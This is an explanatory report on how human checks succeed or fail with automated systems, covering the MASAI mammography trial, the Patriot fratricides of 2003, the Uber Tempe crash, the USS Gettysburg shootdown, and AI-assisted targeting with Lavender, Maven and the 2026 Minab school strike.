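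Radiologists could see the risk score as they read. The software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until readers turned them on, which they were told to do only at the end. The researchers showed the scores deliberately, essentially to make use of the prevalence effect. They wanted readers to be more cautious about recalling women in the low-risk group, where cancer was rare, and more alert in the high-risk group, where it was more common.

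*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

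| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women included in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost no change in false positives. The drop in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI-supported method was not worse than double reading by more than the preset margin of 20 percent.

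The sensitivity figures, 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, overstate the benefit of AI. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since the two groups were similar at the start, most of the extra cancers would probably have appeared after the two-year follow-up or never caused symptoms, although chance may account for some. Finding cancer earlier can save lives, but treating a harmless cancer hurts the patient. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

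The radiologists were told to recall women in the AI's highest-risk category, about 1 percent of examinations, unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled only 38.9 percent of these women. Hernström and colleagues conclude that the radiologists' ability to discard wrong flags was important in keeping false positives low.

The trial tested the whole procedure, so its results don't separate the benefit of moving the second reader from the benefit of the scores and marks. Two non-randomised comparisons in other programmes had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens while false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 percent. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were about the same.

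*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different use of AI in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Both radiologists still have to read every mammogram under this arrangement, but the AI can't influence those readings.

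### From mammograms to aircraft

Putting most of the human effort where errors are most likely should also work in combat. An air-defence system could require a second person to review "hostile" labels, tracks that have recently crossed and aircraft unlike those in the training data, and leave steady airliners on known routes to one reviewer. MASAI also gives some reassurance that people who have the image and enough time can reject a large share of a good system's strongest warnings.

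But a recall in MASAI led to more tests rather than directly to treatment, so there was always another check with fresh evidence before anything irreversible happened. About 70 percent of the recalled women did not have cancer. The military equivalent of a recall is sending a patrol aircraft for a closer look. It would be disastrous for a system to fire with the same precision, because about 70 percent of its targets would be wrong.

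Hostile aircraft may also be far rarer than cancers. In the AI group, about one woman in 126 had a cancer found at screening or in the interval afterwards. If there were 4,000 friendly aircraft for every hostile one, only about 1.4 percent of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-positive rates.

Unlike a cancer, an enemy may deliberately try to get a low risk score. If one kind of flight path reliably escapes a second look, an enemy has a reason to find and use it. An enemy can also make the human check harder by imitating civilians. In a simulated shooting task that Bryant describes, participants shot more friends when friends might have a conspicuous feature normally associated with enemies. They missed more enemies when the enemies' features were uncertain.

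The MASAI researchers could determine who had cancer from biopsies, a cancer registry and two years of follow-up. The radiologists also learned what happened to many of the women they recalled. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this feedback may help explain why the increase in detection was 29 percent over the whole trial but only 20 percent among the first 80,000 women. Military operators seldom find out what a distant target was, and they are even less likely to learn about the ones they let go.

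Realistic tests with soldiers are also hard to arrange. The Canadian project planned a field experiment on combat identification but abandoned it because the team couldn't find an exercise with enough experimental control. Organisers were reluctant to change their training plans. At a large exercise in Florida in 2008, the forward air controllers, who make many of the key identification decisions, produced no data because they were helping to run the event.

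### Advice that people can check

The medical trials suggest that people add most when they can check advice quickly. In a trial with 685 patients, AI pointed out possible growths during a colonoscopy, and the doctor could look straight at each spot and judge it. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8 percent of patients with the AI and 40.4 percent without it.

In another trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a model far weaker than today's, had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Access to the model therefore helped physicians little, and the trial did not establish why. Sánchez suggests that checking a full diagnosis takes about as much work as making one, so physicians could not easily tell when the model was right. This is still a hypothesis,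 but it fits both trials.

When the claim "this aircraft is hostile" is correct, it is easier to check than "strike these five targets in this order", provided the reviewer has a camera image or other fresh evidence. A reviewer of the ranked list would have to examine the targets' identities, their priorities and the likely effects of each strike. A check after the recommendation can catch errors from every earlier stage, but it is also the most demanding for the reviewer.

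*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 US military aviators on several simulated flying tasks at once, with automation that was 70 or 90 percent reliable. The aviators were more likely to follow the automation's prompts when their mental workload was high, and they scored higher when they used the automation more. How much they said they trusted it did not predict how much they used it, so asking operators about their trust is a poor way to find out whether they are checking.

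Using an aid doesn't necessarily slow people down. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry Friendly Fire Engagements* found no practical increase in reaction time when people used an identification system on an M16A2 rifle. The aid's reliability also made no significant difference to the number of threats they missed. But querying a target from a rifle is much less work than reading a track's history, so the result is weak evidence about delays in a command centre.

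People may also lose some of their skill when software does part of the work. A Polish study looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study covered only three months on either side of the change, and differences between the patients could explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, operators who usually work with an AI system may be less able to spot its mistakes or take over if it fails.

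## Accident investigations: Patriot, the Tempe crash and USS Gettysburg

Accident investigators trace the harm back to the first error, then identify what passed that error on and which check should have stopped it, whereas experimenters decide in advance which advice will be wrong. Investigators have done this for accidents involving a largely automatic air-defence system, a self-driving car, and a warship whose crew made the firing decision themselves.

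### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005) judged them a substantial success. They fired at all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed eight successes, the ninth was probable, and none of the missiles did any damage.

Patriot units also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. In the Army Research Laboratory report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American units: the nine against missiles and these two. The friendly-fire rate was therefore 18 percent.

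Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30-day campaign, and about 60 Patriot fire units were deployed. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to one enemy missile. It estimated that batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could end in a shootdown. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but because real targets were so rare, nearly one engagement in five hit a friendly aircraft.

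The 18 percent rate comes from only 11 engagements, so it is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. The ratio of 4,000 to one is an average for the whole campaign, including many flights that probably never came near a battery.

### How the Tornado became a missile

The first error in the Tornado's case was that the software classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, so this was one of the few misclassifications that could lead to a launch.

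Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have helped correct the error. Mode 4, the encrypted version then in use, performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix this known weakness properly.

Other radars might also have shown that the object was an aircraft. But the communication links and the ability to correlate tracks from different sensors were, in the Defense Science Board's words, "simply not there", although people tended to assume that Patriot, radar planes and Aegis ships routinely exchanged data and matched their tracks. A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. The public summary does not say how much each fault contributed to each shootdown, and it says the data are often too thin to establish exact causes.

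The crew was the remaining check, and the operators did roughly what the Army had trained them to do. According to Hawley, operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught operators about it. Patriot's culture instead emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of routine drills, and inexperienced people often held key positions.

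*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces part of the trouble to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, which had a much smaller risk of confusing a missile with a friendly plane. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed it to engage Iraqi Scud missiles and Patriot seemed to do well. The Army came out of the war confident in Patriot, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft.

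### A second look that fired the missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had fire units stay in automatic mode but keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a launch. The F/A-18 was lost while this arrangement was in place.

In Hawley's account, a Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the units should prepare. But the units were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Towards the end of its flight, the interceptor steers itself using its own seeker. With no ballistic missile there, the seeker found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

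Hawley's earlier report says that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The later account places the first error earlier, at detection, which changes the remedy. If the track did not correspond to a real aircraft, better classification of aircraft would not have helped, and even a perfect IFF query of the track might have received no reply. A second radar that detected nothing there would have been much more useful.

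The new checkpoint failed because readying the launchers, which was supposed to come before the decision to fire, amounted to that decision when the system was in automatic mode. The tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, so the crew had one more chance to stop the engagement. An Army board of inquiry concluded that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls that conclusion hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted.

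### What the Patriot inquiries recommended

The Defense Science Board recommended that the military repair Mode 4, set up safe return corridors for aircraft and improve the exchange of data between air-defence systems. It also called for giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. Hawley's team wanted a review of what operators were supposed to do, and crews with more expertise. Hawley quotes the classified version of the board's report, which proposed training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

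The first remedy came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. In Hawley's view, the rule took Patriot out of the fight, and it was luck that no more missiles came.

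By 2017 the Army had added oversight of engagement decisions and was teaching crews to question the system's labels. But it had not made training much longer, and crews still moved on before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, came to doubt that more human supervision could solve the problem. People are poor at watching a system that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. He still favours a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack, in which operators could not keep up.

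The recommendation for more operator control may still be right despite his doubts, but they suggest improving the links between units before extending training. An operator in an isolated battery, with unreliable IFF and no tracks from other radars, has little to check the software's label against. Better links would provide that information, and longer training would then make the operator more likely to check the label correctly.

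### The Tempe crash, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system used data from radar, cameras and lidar to label objects and predict their paths, then planned the car's movements from those predictions. No person checked the labels or predictions before the system used them, though an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

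The *Vehicle Automation Report* by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what the software did. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
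| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

The system detected Herzberg early and kept tracking her, but never labelled her a pedestrian. The wrong labels did so much harm because the next stage, which predicted where an object would go, stopped using the object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. A few seconds of positions would have shown that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software disregarded them each time it relabelled her.

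The software then filled the gap with an assumption based on the label. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary and expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along the lane. Even when a label lasted long enough for a little history to build up, the software predicted that she would continue up the left lane, out of the car's way. A longer history might have corrected this assumption, but the software lost her history each time the label changed.

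The system assigned no destination to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict the person's path from their observed speed if it kept labelling them a pedestrian. Smart Cities Dive attributed the crash to software that was not programmed to react to jaywalkers, which is close but too broad. The system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, so it applied neither rule to her.

### Braking delayed by design

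The car detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake for the next second. Uber's engineers called this delay "action suppression". It gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. The engineers added it because they expected the experimental system to raise false alarms, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous.

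After the pause, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision without decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking too abruptly. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop, so it has to start braking a little over two seconds before it would reach the obstacle. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have been just early enough. At 1.2 seconds the car could no longer stop in time, but if it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at less than 20 miles per hour instead of 39.

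The pause guarded against false alarms, and its designers relied on the operator to respond when an alarm was real. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

### The two checks in the car

Volvo had equipped the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. This separately developed system could have provided a second assessment, but it was inactive while Uber's system was driving. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

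The last safeguard was the operator, who could see the road directly, while the software's later stages relied on the faulty labels. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The agency named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). A second operator might have noticed that the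 first was looking at a phone.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and to leave Volvo's safety systems on. According to Fortune, the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because engineers who know exactly how a crash happened can fix that case without fixing similar ones.

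### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. On the night of 21 December 2024, the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, who answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Late that night, the cruiser fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18s as they returned. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other.

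The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the technical faults the investigation found. The ship's IFF failed intermittently, sometimes showing out-of-date information and sometimes not displaying replies in Mode 5, the newer encrypted version. The Link 16 data link had deteriorated over several weeks. The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

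The cruiser's crew was also poorly informed. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the ship had taken no part in planning the strikes and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. Its crew did not properly understand when the aircraft would return. Some believed that all of them had already landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The watch was also changing as the jets came back, and the new operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

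The jets therefore appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", which was accurate in a sense, since the system had not identified them. The crew then mistook them for cruise missiles.

Their belief that IFF was working made this step much easier. If a working system gets replies from 95 percent of friendly aircraft and from no enemies, silence is 20 times as likely from an enemy aircraft as from a friendly one. If the system is down, no replies get through, so silence is no evidence either way. Operators who do not know about the fault will still treat silence as strong evidence that the aircraft is an enemy.

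### The evidence that the jets were friendly

The investigation found that, even with the faulty picture, the captain's decision was wrong given the "totality of information" available, and that "multiple data points" should have shown the jets to be friendly. People on watch across the carrier's group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not intervene forcefully, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

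Air Force Times reports that at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, a military lawyer on the group's staff noticed friendly "blue tracks" where the system had previously shown an anti-ship missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer monitoring the battle gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26, so the warning may have come too late for the first jet. Task & Purpose reports that the investigation found the admiral in command should have stopped the shot at the second jet.

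Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three similar cruisers, described more contrary evidence in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. His details are less certain than the official ones because he wrote months before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources. In his account, one operator on the Gettysburg did receive a positive IFF reply from the jet. The ship then shut down part of its radar for the helicopter, and when the radar picked up the jet again, someone identified it as an incoming missile.

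If that is right, the crew had the correct identity and lost it when the track broke.

Eyer adds that another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the ship's software. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough to be heard over the noise.

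He also describes an automatic check in which the ship queries the target's IFF before launching a missile and cannot fire if it receives a positive Mode 5 reply. But a fault in the software that handled those replies could delay them, along with Link 16 position reports and reports of radar emissions. Three apparently separate ways of recognising a friend could therefore fail together, and the last automatic check before launch relied on one of them.

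The official findings support part of this, listing deficiencies in the ship's IFF and in the position reports it received over Link 16. According to TWZ, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in the Aegis combat system.

Eyer thought the combination of faults had made the engagement inevitable, but the investigation concluded that people at several levels could have prevented it. His own account fits the investigation's conclusion better, because he names several people who could have stopped the shot by speaking up.

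The Navy's public explanation mostly blames people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion in the group, and does not mention the IFF or the data link. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports a finding that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the information from their equipment, which connects the human and technical failures. Better training might have led them to doubt it, but the previous watch could also have told them that IFF was failing. The Navy has since begun 15 training initiatives as well as repairing the software.

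### Comparing the accidents

| Accident | First error | What carried it on | Last check | Why the check failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Plane labelled as a missile | Poor IFF and weak links to other radars | Patriot crew | Trained to trust the software |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Track of a missile that did not exist | Automatic firing mode | Launchers on standby | Readying them caused a launch |
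| Tempe, 2018 | Wrong and changing labels | Loss of track history | Operator in the car | Looking towards a phone |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Friendly jet shown as "unknown" | Belief that IFF was working | Captain and group staff | Warnings unheard, late or too weak |

In Tempe and on the Gettysburg, later stages treated missing information as evidence. The car's software predicted that an object with no history would stay still. The cruiser's crew took the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of an enemy. A system can reduce this risk by passing on why information is missing. "Speed not yet known" should lead to more caution than "stationary", and "IFF not working" should raise less suspicion than "no reply".

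Both systems also gave signs that their data were unreliable. Uber's software changed its label for Herzberg at least half a dozen times in about four seconds. A simple monitor could have counted the changes and slowed the car without identifying her. On the Gettysburg, people from earlier watches knew that IFF kept failing. A warning beside every "unknown" label would have passed that knowledge to later watches. Such monitors would raise false alarms, and a car that slowed for every unstable label might be hard to use in traffic.

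Each of these systems had a person who could intervene, so having one was not enough to make a system safe. Those people lacked different things. The Patriot crews were watching their screens but had little independent evidence. The operator in Tempe had excellent independent evidence in front of her but was not looking at it. On the Gettysburg and the carrier, several people apparently had useful evidence, but they did not bring it together in time for the captain to act on it.

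The accidents also differed in how much time people had. The operator in Tempe had at most 5.6 seconds from the first detection, and a Patriot crew facing a real ballistic missile may have little time to deliberate. The Navy's investigators believed the Gettysburg's group had enough time, so that accident is the strongest evidence that moving the decision from software to people does not by itself remove an upstream error.

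### The errors that nobody investigates

None of these investigations can show how often the same checks worked. Suppose two wrong Patriot engagements got past the crews in 2003. The crews might have caught 99 percent of about 200 such errors, or there might have been only two errors and the crews caught neither.

The reports of close calls in 1991 suggest that Patriot had confused friendly aircraft with targets before, and the later operational tests show that it could happen again. The Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly jet without firing at it, according to Task & Purpose. Someone may have recognised the jet, or the ship may have stopped shooting for another reason. If someone did recognise it, knowing what they noticed would help designers as much as knowing what caused the other two engagements.

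An investigation of one night cannot show whether the Gettysburg's crew was unusually careless or other crews had been luckier. Air Force Times cites a count of more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces since October 2023, and more than 30 American warships took part in the fighting. Their crews must have correctly identified many friendly aircraft in that time, perhaps sometimes with the same faulty software.

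Investigators also know that the jets were friendly, so they can pick out each piece of evidence that pointed that way. The crew saw that evidence among signs of a real attack, and similar evidence may have been wrong on other nights. To judge whether the evidence should have convinced the crew, investigators would need to know how often it appeared when the object really was a missile.

Some of the missing figures could come from ordinary operations. If a system recorded every label that a person changed, and analysts later established which changes were right, they could estimate how many errors the person corrected and how many the person introduced. These records would miss errors that nobody noticed and that did no harm. To count those, testers would have to plant false tracks and wrong labels in exercises without warning the crew.

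## AI-assisted targeting in use: Lavender, Maven and the Minab school strike

Armed forces publish very little about how often their targeting software is wrong. The best-known figures come from journalists' reports in 2024 on Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, and Maven, the American system later used in Iran. These figures measure several different things, but none measures the chance that a strike hits the wrong target.

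### Lavender's 90 percent

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the magazine +972 that the Israeli army was using Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the software drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000.

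According to the officers, staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that about 90 percent were connected to Hamas. The army then approved wider use of Lavender's lists. The 90 percent is an estimate of precision. If it held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Nearly everyone Lavender scored was a civilian, so if it scored about two million people, a false-hostile rate below 0.2 percent could produce that many mistakes.

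The estimate also depends on how staff decided who was a militant. They presumably relied on the army's own intelligence, so a false report that caused an error in Lavender's output could have misled them too. One officer said the boundary was vague, and asked whether someone who helps Hamas without being paid by it should count. The officers also said the army sometimes lowered the score needed to mark someone when it wanted more targets. A lower cutoff includes weaker cases, so a precision measured at one cutoff doesn't apply at another.

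Some of the mistakes they described resemble track swaps. Lavender could mark a person who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. With the phone, the original identification may have been right, but the label stayed with the phone when someone else began using it.

The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but it can't tell a militant from another man with the same name. Reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and about 12,300 hours, or six weeks for 50 officers, at 20 minutes each.

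Even a perfect measurement of Lavender's precision would not cover the later stages of targeting. The officers said that the army usually attacked marked men at home and used other software to signal when the men arrived. A man could leave before the bomb fell, and a strike on a correctly identified militant could still kill his family and neighbours.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that people handled the output but disagree about how much independent judgement they used. The army has not released records that would settle this, so the 90 percent figure still comes from an anonymous account of a small internal test.

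### Maven's recognition scores

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video automatically. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time. Maven was correct about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in snow.

These figures cover only the reading of images, and they appear to be detection rates. They don't measure how often Maven mistook something else for a tank, which can matter more. Suppose one vehicle in 100 is a tank, and the software finds 60 percent of tanks but also labels 1 percent of other vehicles as tanks. Only 38 percent of the vehicles it labels as tanks would then be tanks. Raising the detection rate to the analysts' 84 percent would raise that share only to 46 percent, but cutting the rate of false labels to 0.1 percent would raise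 it to 86 percent.

Bloomberg also reported that one officer could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which works out to 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. These figures don't show whether the officer's decisions got better or worse.

These numbers are nearly three years old, and Maven has changed a lot since then. The current Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, can also suggest targets, according to the Semafor news article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). How accurately Maven recognises tanks has little bearing on the target in Minab, a building that had been in a military database for years.

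### How a school stayed on the target list

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. On the first morning, American cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base.

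The building had once been part of that base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, lists changes to the site between 2013 and 2016: a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down, and the school gained three public entrances and a painted sports field. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target information to American commands, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reportedly used this information to set the strike's coordinates.

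One analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Reviewers looked at the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry in the database, known as MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late.

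Senator Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to the defense secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If reviewers looked only at the evidence behind the original label, revalidation added little and may have made old information look current.

The MIDB and MARS databases both carried warnings that information about targets in Iran needed updating before use, according to a July CNN investigation summarized by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026). Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a later CNN report by Cohen, cites two sources who gave the reason as "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

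Staff had time to update only some of the list. They began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to American forces. This made sense, since information about mobile targets also goes out of date quickly. But it left old labels on fixed sites, where a building could have changed use without anyone correcting the database. Commanders could probably have postponed strikes on fixed sites more easily, because most would still have been there a few days later.

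The warnings may have been too common to be much help. Suppose one site in 100 on a target list is no longer military, and a warning appears on every such site and on half of the others. A warning then raises the chance that a site is no longer military from 1 percent to only about 2 percent. A commander who saw hundreds of warnings, nearly all on real military sites, could easily learn to ignore them. A recent photograph would have been much more informative. CNN found that a satellite image from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the schoolyard.

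### What people approved

A person probably made the final decision. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed so, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This fits normal American procedure, under which a commander approves each target and military lawyers review the target list. But Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's old label would not have found the error, even if the lawyers applied the law correctly.

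Two other checks might have found it. The first, target vetting, is an optional military process for testing whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered vetting for this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The second is a repeat review. Semafor's sources said reviewers normally look at targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours and can ask for software to compare old and new images. It is also unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

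The Pentagon had also cut about 90 percent of the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths, leaving fewer than 20 people, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. At Central Command the team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

There may have been one more chance to limit the harm. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound, and that the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. Other accounts mention two missiles. It is not known whether anyone saw the result of the first impact in time to stop the rest.

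### How many people died

AFP's *What we know about the strike on an Iran school* (2026) reported in March that AFP journalists could not reach the site to verify the Iranian toll. Human Rights Watch (2026) examined lists with dozens of names and matched some of the names to labels on body bags and caskets. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, last updated its assessment in October. Michigan Public (2026) carried an early estimate from the American broadcaster NPR.

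| Source of the figure | People killed |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Iranian authorities, in Human Rights Watch | At least 175 |
| NPR, in Michigan Public | At least 165 |
| Airwars | At least 157, with at least 95 wounded |
| UN mission, in EconoTimes | 157 |
| Bloomberg, in Erfan | More than 150, including at least 123 children |

Several of these figures are minimums, so they don't necessarily conflict. The totals are fairly close, but the number of children is less certain.

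### The dispute over AI's part

Semafor's article appeared 18 days after the strike, when many people suspected that AI had chosen the school. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Semafor that the base was probably a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance, and would have come from a list the military had built over decades. They said that AI at the time mostly helped identify moving or unknown targets. They blamed analysts for missing changes in the satellite images, and for either missing public information about the school or failing to put it in the database.

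In September, a Bloomberg investigation drawing on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry attributed a larger role to AI. According to Erfan, these officials described three failures: outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm staff, and over-reliance on AI under time pressure. Staff using Maven did work in minutes that had once taken hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about the site, but it did not. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *в США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026) also lists outdated intelligence and excessive trust in AI among the causes Bloomberg reported.

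Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", overstates this evidence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

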